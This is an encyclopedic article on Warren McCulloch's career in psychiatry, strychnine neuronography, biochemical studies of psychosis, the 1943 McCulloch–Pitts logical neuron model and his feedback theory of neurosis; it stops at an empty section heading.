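# Warren McCulloch's career in psychiatry, brain physiology and cybernetics

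## How did McCulloch come to brain research by way of philosophy and psychiatry?

Warren Sturgis McCulloch (1898–1969) was an American physician and neurophysiologist who tried to explain thinking by the workings of nerve cells. In 1943 he and the young logician Walter Pitts published the first logical model of a network of nerve cells, and from 1946 to 1953 he chaired the Macy conferences, ten meetings on feedback in organisms and machines. Much of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of those meetings. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. By then McCulloch was middle-aged and had studied philosophy, psychology and medicine, worked in a mental hospital, and spent seven years at Yale experimenting on the brain.

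Emergent Publications, which hosts his collected papers online, lists his posts as follows.

| Years | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–1928 | Intern and resident in neurology | Bellevue Hospital, New York |
| 1928–1930 | Research on experimental epilepsy | Columbia University |
| 1930–1931 | Research on head injuries; teaching at Seth Low Junior College | Bellevue Hospital |
| 1931–1932 | Graduate work in mathematical physics | New York University |
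| 1932–1934 | Resident on the admission service | Rockland State Hospital, Orangeburg, New York |
| 1934–1941 | Honorary research fellow, then Sterling Fellow, instructor and research assistant | Laboratory of Neurophysiology, Yale |
| 1941–1952 | Director of the Laboratory of Basic Research; associate professor, from 1945 professor, of psychiatry | Neuropsychiatric Institute, University of Illinois, Chicago |
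| 1952–1969 | Staff member, Research Laboratory of Electronics | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 1963–1969 | Consultant on science and technology | Office of the US President |

The archival catalogue SNAC, in its entry *McCulloch, Warren S. (Warren Sturgis), 1898-*, gives 1948 as the end of his time in Illinois. That is probably a mistake, since his wife, Rook McCulloch, in her *Foreword* to the collected papers, also gives 1952 as the year he moved to MIT.

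### Haverford, Yale and Columbia

McCulloch grew up in Orange, New Jersey, and thought of becoming a missionary and later a minister. In 1916 he entered Haverford, a Quaker college in Pennsylvania. There he told the philosopher Rufus Jones that he wanted to know what a number is that a man can know it, and what a man is that he can know a number. Jones replied that McCulloch would be busy for as long as he lived. The historian Tara Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002), dates the exchange to 1917. McCulloch thought mathematicians had already answered the first question, and he made the second, about what sort of creature could grasp a number, his life's work.

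Haverford had no naval training programme, so McCulloch transferred to Yale during the First World War to join one. He stayed there after his service and took his BA in philosophy and psychology in 1921. Late in life, in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, he described a puzzle about perception from his reading in those years. Suppose that a person can just notice a 2 per cent difference in weight, and that each pillbox in a row weighs 1 per cent more than the one before. The person cannot tell any box from its neighbour but can tell it from the box two places away. McCulloch concluded that the small differences must reach the nervous system as signals that are too weak to notice individually but become noticeable when they add up. He looked for the unit signal and found a candidate in Descartes, who had imagined nerves as bundles of fluid-filled tubes. A single pulse of pressure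 in a tube would be "true" if the proper stimulus had set it off, and "false" if it had started partway along the tube.

In his 1923 master's thesis in psychology at Columbia, McCulloch set out to disprove a claim by Jay Hambidge of the Yale Art School, who measured Greek vases. Hambidge had told him that most people prefer rectangles whose sides are in the ratio of a square root to one, or in the golden section, about 1.618 to 1. McCulloch drew white outlines on black cards and asked people which of two shapes they liked better, or had them set an adjustable card to the shape they liked best. Architects, sculptors and painters quickly settled on Hambidge's rectangles, and people with less practice took longer to do so. The precision of the settings astonished McCulloch. A man who could not detect a difference of less than 2 per cent in length would set the card correctly to the third decimal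 place, so McCulloch needed a vernier scale to read it. He took this as proof that people perceive relations directly. His account, written more than forty years later, doesn't include the number of subjects or a table of their settings, so it is better evidence of what convinced him than of how people see rectangles.

That autumn he entered Columbia's medical school. His declared aim was to learn enough physiology to understand how brains work. He received his MD in 1927 and joined the neurological service at Bellevue Hospital, where a fellow intern, Samuel Bernard Wortis, accused him of trying to write an equation for the brain.

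### The psychon and the closed loop

From 1920 McCulloch tried to construct a logic of transitive verbs that covered both action and perception. He gave it up in 1923 and turned to the logic of propositions, statements that are either true or false. That year he also talked at length with the geneticist T. H. Morgan, who was troubled that a gene had to be both a piece of matter on a chromosome and a determinant of an animal's properties. McCulloch drew from this the idea of a least message, one that could pass through ranks of nerve cells much as inheritance passes through generations.

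He called his own least unit the psychon. It was to be the simplest possible mental event, and in a recollection of 1961 that Abraham quotes, he gave it four properties:

1. It either happened or did not happen.
2. It happened only if its cause had happened, so that its occurrence implied that earlier event.
3. It proposed this to later psychons.
4. Psychons could combine to make the equivalent of more complicated propositions about what had gone before.

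McCulloch compared the psychon to the atom in chemistry and the gene in genetics, except that a psychon was an event and did not last. Around 1929 he saw that nerve impulses would fit the description. An impulse is all-or-none, meaning that the cell either fires fully or does not fire. Activity reaching the cell causes the impulse, which then acts on other cells. If a cell fires only when two others have both fired, its impulse amounts to the statement that both did.

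The 1929 date rests on McCulloch's memory. Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist who later worked closely with him, wrote in his *Introduction to Volume I* of the collected papers that McCulloch's thinking stayed rather vague until the early 1940s, and that the idea of building logic into a structure of neurons came only with Pitts. The two accounts are compatible if McCulloch had the match in 1929 but no calculus for it. His memories of teaching at Seth Low Junior College, in Brooklyn, support this reading. There he explored his theory of information flowing through ranks of neurons, very successfully by his own account, until he tried to close the loop.

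McCulloch had clinical reasons to want a theory that allowed closed loops, chains of nerve cells that return to their start. Many of his patients at Bellevue had the tremor of Parkinsonism after encephalitis, and he and Wortis argued about whether its rhythm came from impulses circling from the spinal cord to the muscle and back, or from something inside the brain that reverberated at three to five beats a second and sent out the signals. They also wondered whether epilepsy was a vicious circle within the brain. But by the second property of the psychon, each event implies an earlier one, so an event in a closed loop would be among its own causes. As McCulloch put it, "one cannot be one's own ancestor". He lacked the notion of delay. If an impulse takes time to travel round the loop, the cell's firing now and its firing a moment ago are different events, and the contradiction disappears.

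McCulloch found little help in physiology. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the anatomist of nerve cells, had suggested that there were loops inside the central nervous system, but nobody had produced convincing pictures of one. Lawrence Kubie published a theoretical paper on excitation moving in closed circuits in 1930, but McCulloch missed it. He took a year of mathematical physics at New York University, knowing he needed more intellectual tools but not which ones.

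### Rockland State Hospital and von Domarus

McCulloch went to Rockland, a state mental hospital, in 1932 because he needed the money in the depth of the Depression. He worked as a resident on the admission service. He recalled much more about a colleague, Eilhard von Domarus (1893–1958), than about the patients. Von Domarus was a German psychiatrist and trained philosopher who had emigrated in 1928.

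Von Domarus wanted to join the science of the brain to a philosophy of mind. He approached schizophrenia as a problem in logic and presented a paper on its specific laws of logic at the 1939 meeting of the American Psychiatric Association. According to Abraham, McCulloch learned from him to see the logical difficulties in schizophrenia and psychopathy as a philosopher would, rather than as a clinician would. One lesson concerned the word "consciousness". Von Domarus held that its important meaning in forensic medicine is a relation among two people and a thing. One person is conscious of the thing with the other when both could testify to it, so the relation can't be found inside one person's head. McCulloch contrasted this with an older sense, taken from the medieval philosopher Peter Abelard, of things thought about together, which a single brain or a computer could contain.

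The two men also worked on von Domarus's doctoral thesis for the Yale philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. McCulloch recalled that the text mixed German, English, Latin and Greek, and that they spent over a year of nightly sessions at Rockland putting it into English. This does not fit Abraham's dates, which are 1930 for the thesis and 1932 for the doctorate, the year McCulloch arrived at the hospital. She reports that von Domarus acknowledged McCulloch's help, so the help is not in doubt. They may have started before Rockland or kept revising after the degree, or McCulloch may have combined two periods in his memory, but neither account settles which.

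### Dusser de Barenne's method

In 1934 McCulloch returned to Yale to work under Joannes Gregorius Dusser de Barenne (1885–1940), a Dutch physiologist nicknamed "strychnine" after his first paper, on the drug's action. He too had been a psychiatrist, at the Meerenberg asylum from 1911 to 1914. He then worked at Utrecht, visited Charles Sherrington's laboratory at Oxford in 1924, and came to Yale as a professor in 1930.

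Strychnine is a poison that causes convulsions. Dusser de Barenne had found that applying a tiny amount to one spot on an animal's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, made a particular part of the body abnormally sensitive. By applying it to different spots, he could map which parts of the cortex handled bodily sensation, first in cats and then in monkeys. The usual alternative was to cut out tissue and look for what the animal had lost. Strychnine did less damage and produced definite signs of excitation, whereas surgery often left only vague impairments.

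Dusser de Barenne was an obstinate experimenter. His wife died suddenly on a lecture trip to Ithaca, New York, according to Hogenhuis (2022) in *J.G. Dusser de Barenne 1885-1940*. McCulloch writes in his obituary, *Joannes Gregorius Dusser de Barenne (1885-1940)*, that after her death Dusser de Barenne lay awake trying to work out how to find which layers of the cortex are needed for sensation. One night he pictured an egg cooking slowly, ran to the laboratory, heated a brass rod in boiling water and laid it on a cortex. This gave him a way to destroy the layers selectively. McCulloch also recalls an experiment in which the two of them repeated one observation every three minutes for 55 hours.

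Their first joint work used electrical stimulation. They found, for instance, that if they stimulated a point on the motor cortex twice, 13 seconds apart, the second response was much smaller. Then Dusser de Barenne agreed to put strychnine on the cortex and watch the oscillograph, an instrument that records changing voltages. It recorded large, rapid swings, which they called strychnine spikes. In 1936 they published their first paper using the combined method, which became known as strychnine neuronography.

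### One experiment, step by step

Dusser de Barenne and McCulloch gave the fullest early description in *Functional Organization the Sensory Cortex of the Monkey (Macaca Mulatta)* (1938). They studied most of the macaques under full anaesthesia. They operated on others under anaesthesia and then studied them awake, paralysed with curare.

In one example, the experimenters studied areas 6a and 4, two regions near the front of what they called the sensory cortex. Anatomists had numbered these areas in maps of the cortex by cell structure. The experimenters exposed the brain, placed pairs of fine silver electrodes 3 to 4 millimetres apart on the areas, and recorded the ordinary activity. They then touched between 1 and 4 square millimetres of area 6a with cotton or filter paper moistened with a 3 per cent strychnine solution, dyed blue. Activity at that spot increased within seconds. Spikes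 began after 30 to 60 seconds and were fully developed in two or three minutes. Spikes also appeared in area 4. After 20 to 40 minutes the record had usually returned to normal.

On April 23, 1936 they ran the reverse test, putting strychnine on a spot in the leg part of area 4. Spikes appeared throughout that part and in leg areas 2 and 5, but not in area 6a. So 6a "fires" 4, but not the reverse. If strychnine acts on the bodies of nerve cells, this is because cells in 6a send fibres into 4 and no cells in 4 send fibres to 6a. In the same animal they then stimulated area 4 electrically, at 4.5 volts for four seconds. The activity that outlasted the stimulus appeared in the other leg areas they recorded, but again not in 6a.

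The inference has several weak points, which the two men tried to address. One is that the drug might have spread, but the pattern of spikes was specific to each treated area and persisted when they burned a ring through the full thickness of the cortex around the treated spot. Strychnine injected into the white matter below, which contains fibres but no cell bodies, produced no spikes in the cortex.

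A harder problem is that strychnine might act on the endings of incoming fibres and send impulses backwards, which would reverse every arrow on the map. Dusser de Barenne and McCulloch addressed this in *Physiological Delimitation of Neurones in the Central Nervous System* (1939) with evidence from the spinal cord. Fibres from many levels of the nervous system end in each segment of the cord. If strychnine applied to one segment sent impulses backwards along these fibres, the abnormal sensations should be widespread or absent, but they stayed within the area of skin served by that segment.

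Finally, a spike might reach a distant area through a relay of several cells. They thought that a relayed disturbance would arrive small, slow and scattered. To test one case, they removed one hemisphere of a macaque's brain and took the thalamus, the main relay station for sensation, out of the other. They then put strychnine on the cuneate nucleus, a sensory station in the brainstem. Spikes still appeared in the arm area of the cortex 17 and 25 minutes later, and they concluded that some fibres run straight from the brainstem to the cortex. This contradicted the anatomy of the day, and textbooks still describe a relay in the thalamus. The conclusion rested on one animal. Two similar experiments produced no spikes, which they attributed to damage to the pathway that they found at autopsy.

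### What they found

They drew up a table of connections for the part of the sensory cortex that serves the arm by repeating the procedure area by area.

| Strychnine applied to | Spikes also appear in |
|---|---|
| Area 7 | 5, 2, 1, 4 |
| Area 5 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Area 2 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Area 1 | 7, 5, 2 |
| Area 4 | 7, 5, 2, 1 |

Of the ten possible pairs, seven were connected in both directions and three in only one: 7 to 5, 1 to 2, and 4 to 1. The leg had the same arrangement where they could compare it. Strychnine on one of these areas fired nothing outside that area's subdivision, so leg, arm and face had functional boundaries between them. Area 6a was an exception, where strychnine on either the arm or the leg portion fired both subdivisions.

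Strychnine applied to a narrow strip between areas 4 and 6a, which they labelled 4-s, produced spikes behind the central groove of the brain but damped the electrical activity of area 4, which took 20 to 25 minutes to recover. Strychnine on area 1 had a similar effect within that area's own subdivision. They left this suppression off their diagram of connections because they did not think direct links within the cortex caused it.

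Dusser de Barenne and McCulloch also extended the maps below the cortex. Their paper *The Direct Functional Interrelation of Sensory Cortex and Optic Thalamus* examined how the cortex and the thalamus affect each other. They made one discovery by accident, when they forgot to orient an animal's head and electrodes meant for the thalamus landed in the globus pallidus, a deeper structure, where they picked up spikes from the brainstem. A search of the literature showed that the anatomist Bechterew had described such a pathway in 1885.

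From macaques they moved to chimpanzees, hoping for finer divisions and a better guide to the human brain. *The Sensory Cortex of the Chimpanzee* (1940), by Bailey, Dusser de Barenne and colleagues, was the last joint paper to appear in Dusser de Barenne's lifetime or soon after his death from a heart attack that June. He and McCulloch had published more than twenty papers together in six years. McCulloch stayed at Yale to finish the remaining papers. One of these, *Functional Organization of Sensory and Adjacent Cortex of the Monkey*, by Dusser de Barenne, Garol and McCulloch, describes how they had set the border of the sensory cortex in chimpanzees. As in the macaque, strychnine applied just outside the border should fire no part of the sensory cortex.

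### How the maps have held up

McCulloch took the method to Chicago in 1941. There Bailey, von Bonin and colleagues looked in monkeys and chimpanzees for the long tracts that anatomists had described between remote parts of a hemisphere in the human brain. They reported finding several in *Long Association Fibers in Cerebral Hemispheres of Monkey and Chimpanzee*. Some of the Chicago group's results also fit the modern account of the vertical occipital fasciculus, a bundle of fibres at the back of the brain.

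Lettvin made the strongest claim for the maps in *Strychnine Neuronography*. He conceded that the method missed connections, but wrote that later anatomy had never shown any connection it reported to be false. He blamed the method's disappearance on the snobbery of high technology. Lettvin was defending a friend's work, and he cited no anatomical studies. The supposed direct path from brainstem to cortex casts doubt on his claim.

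Lettvin also contradicted his friends on a basic point, the direction in which strychnine disturbances travel. In *Physiological Neuronography of the Cortico-Striatal Connections*, Dusser de Barenne, Garol and McCulloch listed as an established fact that these disturbances travel only in the normal direction. Lettvin wrote that incoming fibres do fire backwards. He argued that the method worked anyway because backward volleys are small and last a few milliseconds, while forward ones last 30 or more, and the slow pen recorders of the time barely registered the short ones. That may be right for pen recordings, but the 1938 experiments at Yale used oscillographs, and with fast-moving film the experimenters could measure delays of a few milliseconds. For those results, only the small size of the backward volleys would support his argument.

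*Biological Characteristics of Connection-Wise Resting-State Functional Connectivity Strength* (2019) tested the old strychnine data against 299 brain-scanning runs from four macaques at rest. Activity was more closely correlated between regions with a strychnine connection than between regions without one, and the correlation was higher still where the connection was strong or ran both ways. This is good evidence that the strychnine maps as a whole captured something real about the macaque brain. It doesn't confirm any single connection on them, because correlated activity shows neither which way a fibre runs nor whether a direct fibre exists.

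### Experimental epistemology

At Yale, McCulloch also found a way to pursue in a laboratory the question he had put to Rufus Jones. He called his programme experimental epistemology. Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge, and he aimed to explain how we know things by studying the physiology of the brain. He traced the programme to Kant, who held that the mind brings some of its own structure to experience. Rudolf Magnus, Dusser de Barenne's colleague at Utrecht, had interpreted this idea in terms of the body, holding that the sense organs and nervous system fix in advance the form that impressions can take. If he was right, experimenters could study part of what Kant had left to philosophers.

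McCulloch presented his teacher, Dusser de Barenne, as the heir to this tradition. That seems a little generous, because McCulloch's obituary of him describes a man who was unsure of himself in abstract argument and would insist that a question was either just words or something to settle by experiment at once. McCulloch probably contributed more of the philosophy, and Dusser de Barenne more of the discipline.

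Lettvin thought that the strychnine work led McCulloch towards his later theory. A psychon has to imply what came before it, so a network of psychons needs a direction, and the strychnine experiments showed pathways that carried signals one way. The evidence was weaker than this suggests. Each patch of strychnine covered an enormous number of cells and made them discharge together, which they do not do in ordinary thought, and many of the areas had connections in both directions. The maps could not show what any single neuron computed. McCulloch still had no way to write down a closed loop when he left for Chicago in 1941, at the invitation of the neurologist Percival Bailey.

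## What did he do at the psychiatric institute in Chicago?

Percival Bailey had worked on the chimpanzee maps at Yale while on leave from the University of Illinois. He had earlier hoped to start a division of neuroscience at the University of Chicago, but its administration would not support him. In 1939 he moved to Illinois and became director of the new Neuropsychiatric Institute. According to Abraham, Bailey invited McCulloch and several others from the Yale laboratory to join him. McCulloch was to assemble a team of specialists who could give the university's psychiatry department a biological foundation.

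McCulloch directed the institute's research laboratory, not the institute itself. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, describes him as head of both the institute and the psychiatry department, but Rook McCulloch calls him head of the Research Laboratory, which matches the list of posts in his collected papers. Kay also says he left in 1951, and the SNAC catalogue gives 1948. McCulloch's own report on the laboratory covers September 1941 to September 1952, which counts against both dates.

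McCulloch arrived a few weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor and found an empty basement. War industries had bought up the city's tools, even the hammers and nails, and scientific workers were scarce. He spent much of his time helping refugee scientists from Europe find jobs.

### Epilepsy, schizophrenia and sugar

McCulloch hoped to find the biochemical causes of some psychoses. He thought of schizophrenia as a "scrapbasket" into which doctors threw many different illnesses. He started with carbohydrates because the brain runs almost entirely on sugar and many psychiatric patients were resistant to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. He describes the results in *Studies in Carbohydrate Metabolism and Its Regulation in Health and Disease* (1964).

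To study epilepsy, he and J. Raymond Klein poured liquid air on the exposed brain to freeze it instantly, then analysed its chemistry. During a seizure, lactate and pyruvate built up and the brain nearly exhausted phosphocreatine, its energy reserve. The cells were using energy faster than the blood could supply oxygen. McCulloch suspected that seizures ended because the reserve ran out, but shorter seizures stopped before that could happen.

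The group then asked why convulsions sometimes helped people with schizophrenia. Psychiatrists of the time induced them with electricity or a drug called metrazol, though they didn't know how the treatment worked. In research for the army's Chemical Warfare Service, McCulloch's group had found that sodium cyanide changed the brain's use of sugar in the same way as a seizure. It also silenced the upper parts of the brain for about three minutes. If the chemical changes caused the improvement, cyanide should help too. The group gave it to more than sixty patients, ten times each, and none had a remission. Yet one metrazol convulsion, or a couple of electrical ones, later brought some of these patients out of catatonia, a state in which a person may stop moving and speaking.

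McCulloch concluded that the chemical changes were not enough for a remission. The inference is fairly strong, because some patients who had not responded to cyanide did respond to convulsions. But the experiment shut down most of the brain in sick people about six hundred times, and McCulloch doesn't mention consent.

To find out whether the changes were necessary, he needed to study seizures in a brain with plenty of oxygen. Seymour Stein built a pressure tank in which animals breathed pure oxygen until they convulsed. Their brains still became acidic, but the group could not tell whether lactic acid or trapped carbon dioxide was responsible. Stein left for a navy laboratory before they could settle it.

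The work on insulin lasted longer. Ladislas Meduna, who had introduced convulsive therapy, joined the laboratory and developed a test in which he injected a tenth of a unit of insulin per kilogram of body weight and took blood every five minutes for 45 minutes, then less often. In healthy people, blood sugar fell at least 50 per cent below its fasting level within half an hour. In patients with a dreamlike psychosis that Meduna called oneirophrenia, it fell about half as fast and never as far, and a larger dose made no difference. The group also followed a few catatonic patients who recovered and relapsed, and found that their insulin response changed 12 to 72 hours before their behaviour did.

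Because of that timing, McCulloch supposed that the biochemical fault might help cause the psychosis. Meduna had extracted a substance from his patients' urine that raised blood sugar in rats, and the group planned to inject themselves with a purified form to see whether it would make them psychotic. Then Stephen Sherwood came from London and tried a different approach, injecting cholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down the nerve transmitter acetylcholine, into the brain's fluid-filled cavities. In monkeys, the group produced both catatonia and insulin resistance by damaging a small region of the brain. The enzyme removed the insulin resistance, and a little acetylcholine brought both conditions back. So a disorder in the brain could produce the insulin resistance, and McCulloch admitted that his earlier guess was wrong. A few long-term patients at Manteno State Hospital improved after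 receiving the enzyme, some for only a day or two, but none recovered fully.

### Goodwin and feedback

Craig Goodwin, the laboratory's electrical engineer, introduced McCulloch to the theory of feedback by pointing him to James Clerk Maxwell's paper on governors, devices that hold an engine at a steady speed, and H. S. Black's 1934 paper on amplifiers. Black had made amplifiers more stable with negative feedback, which returns part of the output to the input so that it opposes the original signal. Goodwin also helped McCulloch think through the "diseases" of negative feedback. If a correction comes too late or is too strong, the system overshoots and swings back and forth. If the returning signal adds to the error instead of subtracting from it, the error grows.

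McCulloch also learned from Goodwin that when the mathematics of a device was too hard, they could build a working model and use that to think. He was already studying a feedback system, blood sugar, but never found out how the brain helps to regulate it. When he and his colleagues injected adrenaline into the fluid around the brain, blood sugar rose. It still rose after they removed the adrenal and pituitary glands and cut the nerve routes they knew of, even in some animals that had all of these operations.

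### Meeting Walter Pitts

Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist from Ukraine, led a group in mathematical biology at the University of Chicago. He believed that biologists should begin with highly simplified cells, just as physicists begin with ideal fluids that do not exist in nature. At Rashevsky's seminar in 1941, McCulloch presented his ideas about information flowing through ranks of neurons. He recalled meeting Walter Pitts there, but Lettvin remembered introducing the two men early in 1942. Both may be right if McCulloch first noticed Pitts at the seminar and got to know him through Lettvin. Pitts and Lettvin soon moved into the McCullochs' house.

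McCulloch remembered Pitts as about seventeen, but Pitts was born in April 1923 and was already eighteen. He had taught himself logic and attended classes at Chicago without registering. He had found flaws in a book by the logician Rudolf Carnap, who then got him a menial job at the university. In Rashevsky's group, Pitts worked on circuits of neurons and the problem of activity that circulates in a loop.

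This problem had stopped McCulloch at Seth Low, and it had since become more pressing. He wanted to use closed loops to explain pain that persists after amputation, as well as anxiety, compulsive behaviour, the early stages of memory and the effects of shock therapy. All of these seemed to continue once something had started them. "Since there obviously were negative feedbacks within the brain, why not regenerative ones?" he asked.

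### The model of 1943

McCulloch and Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" in Rashevsky's journal in 1943. They made five assumptions about their formal neurons:

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. It fires only if a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active together. This number is its threshold.
3. The only delay that matters is at the junction between neurons, so time passes in equal steps.
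4. A single active inhibitory input prevents the neuron from firing.
5. The connections do not change.

They knew that real neurons are more complicated and that learning changes connections. They argued that for any net that learns, one could substitute a fixed net with equivalent behaviour, but they did not claim that the fixed net explained how the real one worked.

A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes AND if its threshold is 2, because both inputs must be active for it to fire. If its threshold is 1, one active input is enough, so it computes OR. In the table, 1 means firing and 0 means not firing. The last column shows exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is active.

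| Input A | Input B | Sum | Threshold 2 (AND) | Threshold 1 (OR) | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron's output comes one step after its inputs. If N₃(t) means that neuron 3 fires at time t, the AND neuron obeys the rule

N₃(t) = N₁(t − 1) AND N₂(t − 1).

No single threshold neuron can compute exclusive-or, even if its inputs differ in strength. Call the strengths a and b and the threshold θ. The neuron must not fire when neither input is active, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire when either input is active alone, so a and b are each at least θ. Then a + b is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are active. Exclusive-or requires it not to fire in that case. Making one input inhibitory does not help, because that input alone could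 never make the neuron fire.

Three neurons can compute exclusive-or. One fires for A without B, another fires for B without A, and the third fires if either of the first two has fired. McCulloch later counted that a single neuron can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, all except exclusive-or and its opposite, "if and only if". With three inputs, a single neuron can compute 104 of the 256 possible functions.

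The time steps also supplied the delay that McCulloch had lacked when he first tried to close the loop. Suppose that neuron N sends an excitatory fibre back to itself, has a threshold of 1 and receives a signal S from outside:

N(t) = S(t − 1) OR N(t − 1).

Once S has fired, N fires at every later step, so anyone who observes N can tell that S fired in the past, but not when. A net's present state and future inputs determine what it will do, and McCulloch and Pitts drew a lesson for psychiatrists from this: "for prognosis, history is never necessary". That holds in the model, where the present state is known exactly. A psychiatrist can't inspect a patient's neurons this way and may need the history to guess their state.

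### What they proved about Turing machines

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing had described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. He argued that it could carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules. Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts remarked that a net with a tape and the means to read and write on it could compute the same numbers as a Turing machine. They said this was easy to show but gave no proof.

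A net needs a tape to compute everything a Turing machine can, because a net of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of firing. Ten neurons, for example, have 1,024. A Turing machine can check whether a string, however long, has as many closing brackets as opening ones by keeping count on its tape. A finite net without a tape can't, because two different counts would eventually leave it in the same state. In 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene worked out exactly which patterns of input a finite net can recognise, and computer scientists now call these patterns regular.

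In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann credited the paper with a stronger result, saying McCulloch and Pitts had proved that finite nets could realise anything that can be put completely and unambiguously into words. This is true of tasks that need a fixed amount of memory but false of the bracket problem, even though that problem can be described in one sentence. In the discussion of the lecture, McCulloch said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine" (quoted in Husbands and Holland, 2012, *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*). Late in life he was more careful and compared his nets to a Turing machine with a finite tape.

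Lettvin called the McCulloch–Pitts theory the only theory of the brain that anyone had ever issued. Rashevsky, who had published equations for small networks of neurons in 1936, might have disagreed. But his equations described continuous changes in excitation, whereas McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron's firing as a statement that could be true or false.

### Was Pitts the driving intelligence?

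Abraham quotes the theoretical neuroscientist Jack Cowan, who considered Pitts "the real driving intelligence" behind McCulloch. McCulloch's recollections support this as far as the mathematics goes. He wrote that "we, I should say Walter Pitts" got the theory into proper form, and that the solution depended on mathematics he himself did not know. McCulloch had been trying to write such a calculus since about 1929, and he had one within two years of meeting Pitts.

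But Cowan's phrase understates McCulloch's part. Before they met, Pitts was working with equations in which excitation varied continuously, following Alston Householder, another member of Rashevsky's group. McCulloch had spent years on the all-or-none psychon, and he brought the physiology and the clinical problems. It seems most likely that Pitts was the driving intelligence in the proofs and that McCulloch chose their subject.

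### Values and universals

In a 1945 paper he wrote alone, "A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets", McCulloch applied the calculus to circular preferences, in which an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nobody can put these preferences on a single scale, since A would have to rank both above and below C. McCulloch showed that a simple net could produce them. One can picture three circuits in a ring, in which A's circuit inhibits B's, B's inhibits C's, and C's inhibits A's. He called such an arrangement a heterarchy, in contrast to a hierarchy. An animal that chooses in this way need not be making mistakes about its own values.

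"How We Know Universals", his 1947 paper with Pitts, proposed two ways a brain could recognise a square at any size or a chord at any pitch. In the first, a network of neurons produces every shifted or resized version of the input, measures the same property of each and averages the results, so the average is the same whichever version was the original input. In the second, the network brings the input to a standard form, as when the eyes turn to bring an object to the centre of view. Pitts and McCulloch matched these methods to specific layers and structures of the brain, but they presented the circuits only as possible mechanisms and accepted that they might be wrong. Kay considers the paper a model example of McCulloch's experimental epistemology.

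### Neurosis as a closed loop

McCulloch presented his fullest account of mental illness in London in September 1949, at a symposium on psychosurgery and physical treatments in psychiatry. In *Physiological Processes Underlying Psychoneuroses* he described neuroses as "demons" that could haunt machines as well as people. His main example was causalgia, a burning pain that can follow a nerve injury.

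When a healthy hand touches something very hot, pain fibres excite the sympathetic nerves, which direct blood away from the skin. McCulloch argued that in a damaged nerve the outgoing sympathetic impulses leak into neighbouring pain fibres, which excite the sympathetic nerves again, so that the loop sustains itself. Ragnar Granit had found such a leak in cats in 1944, but only after crushing the nerve. Earl Walker had relieved a patient's arm pain by cutting fibres that fed the sympathetic nerve cells, and for several days he could bring the pain back by stimulating those cells.

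Early on, a doctor may end the pain by blocking the loop at any point. Later, blocking it no longer works, and McCulloch inferred that the activity had moved into the spinal cord and eventually the brain. Surgeons sometimes amputated the limb, but the patient then felt the same pain in a phantom limb.

He used the mathematics of feedback to explain why different stimuli caused the same pain. In a negative loop, the returning signal subtracts from the input, and activity settles at a level proportional to the stimulus. In a regenerative loop, it adds to the input, so activity grows with every round until the cells can carry no more. A light touch then produces the same maximum output as a blow, and the patient can no longer tell heat, touch and pain apart. McCulloch thought neuroses worked the same way, but in circuits that involve our wants and the outside world. Such a loop would produce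 one fixed response to many different situations. Memories connected with it would become inaccessible, which would look like repression to a psychoanalyst.

His group had been treating neurotic patients by having them breathe 30 per cent carbon dioxide in oxygen, typically about forty breaths in each of forty sessions. He thought the gas changed the excitability of nerve cells enough to interrupt the loops. Of the first 117 patients, 79 (about two-thirds) were still well about four years later. McCulloch thought this was too many to explain by suggestion, but he reported no comparison group, so some may have recovered without the treatment. The gas made causalgia and severe anxiety worse. He suggested that fatigue had been holding these loops in check and that the gas had removed that fatigue, but the failure with causalgia, his best example of a loop, is still a difficulty for the theory.

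F. L. Golla, the psychiatrist chairing the meeting, doubted that a mechanistic approach could explain neuroses. He pointed out that people leaving pubs at closing time had all taken the same poison, alcohol, but were in very different moods. Explaining this, he said, might require matching the mechanism with what people report about their own minds. He added that living beings could "objectify themselves", which no machine could do. McCulloch replied that he had shown that "machines can and do have ideas and purposes", and that it would not be hard to design one with knowledge of its own thinking.

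McCulloch's reply to Golla depends on his definitions. He defined an idea as the recognition of a pattern that stays the same across different appearances, and a purpose as a condition that negative feedback restores. A thermostat has a purpose under that definition. But Golla was asking about self-knowledge, and McCulloch offered no design for it.

D. A. Pond, a London doctor, asked a more damaging question. A leak in an injured nerve could make a loop regenerative, but what would do so in a brain with no sign of damage? McCulloch had suggested some possible causes in his talk, such as a single terrible fright or a signal repeated at the wrong rate. Sheep given a mild shock after a warning signal, every minute or every four minutes, became neurotic within weeks. But he had also conceded that the origin of most civilian neuroses was undiscovered and probably undiscoverable.

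### The attack on Freud

McCulloch had opened the London talk by mocking Freud's followers, who in his view had replaced "espionage, confession and conversion" with interviews and transference. He went further in a lecture, "The Past of a Delusion", which the Chicago Literary Club published in 1953. The delusion is psychoanalysis, and the title parodies that of Freud's book on religion, *The Future of an Illusion*. In the lecture, McCulloch often spoke directly to his audience, who were probably members of the club.

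The lecture helped end his good relations with Lawrence Kubie, by then a psychoanalyst and a regular guest at the Macy conferences. Kubie had anticipated McCulloch's loops in a 1930 paper on closed circuits, and in London McCulloch had claimed to describe more exactly what Kubie called the repetitive core of every neurosis. But Kubie had since given up trying to put psychiatry on a physical and quantitative basis, and in 1947 had published a paper on the "fallacious use" of quantitative concepts in psychology. According to Kay, the two men had fallen out badly by 1953. She adds that McCulloch saw deviation from the norm as central to creativity, which may partly explain his hostility to analysts.

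### Psychiatrist and cybernetician

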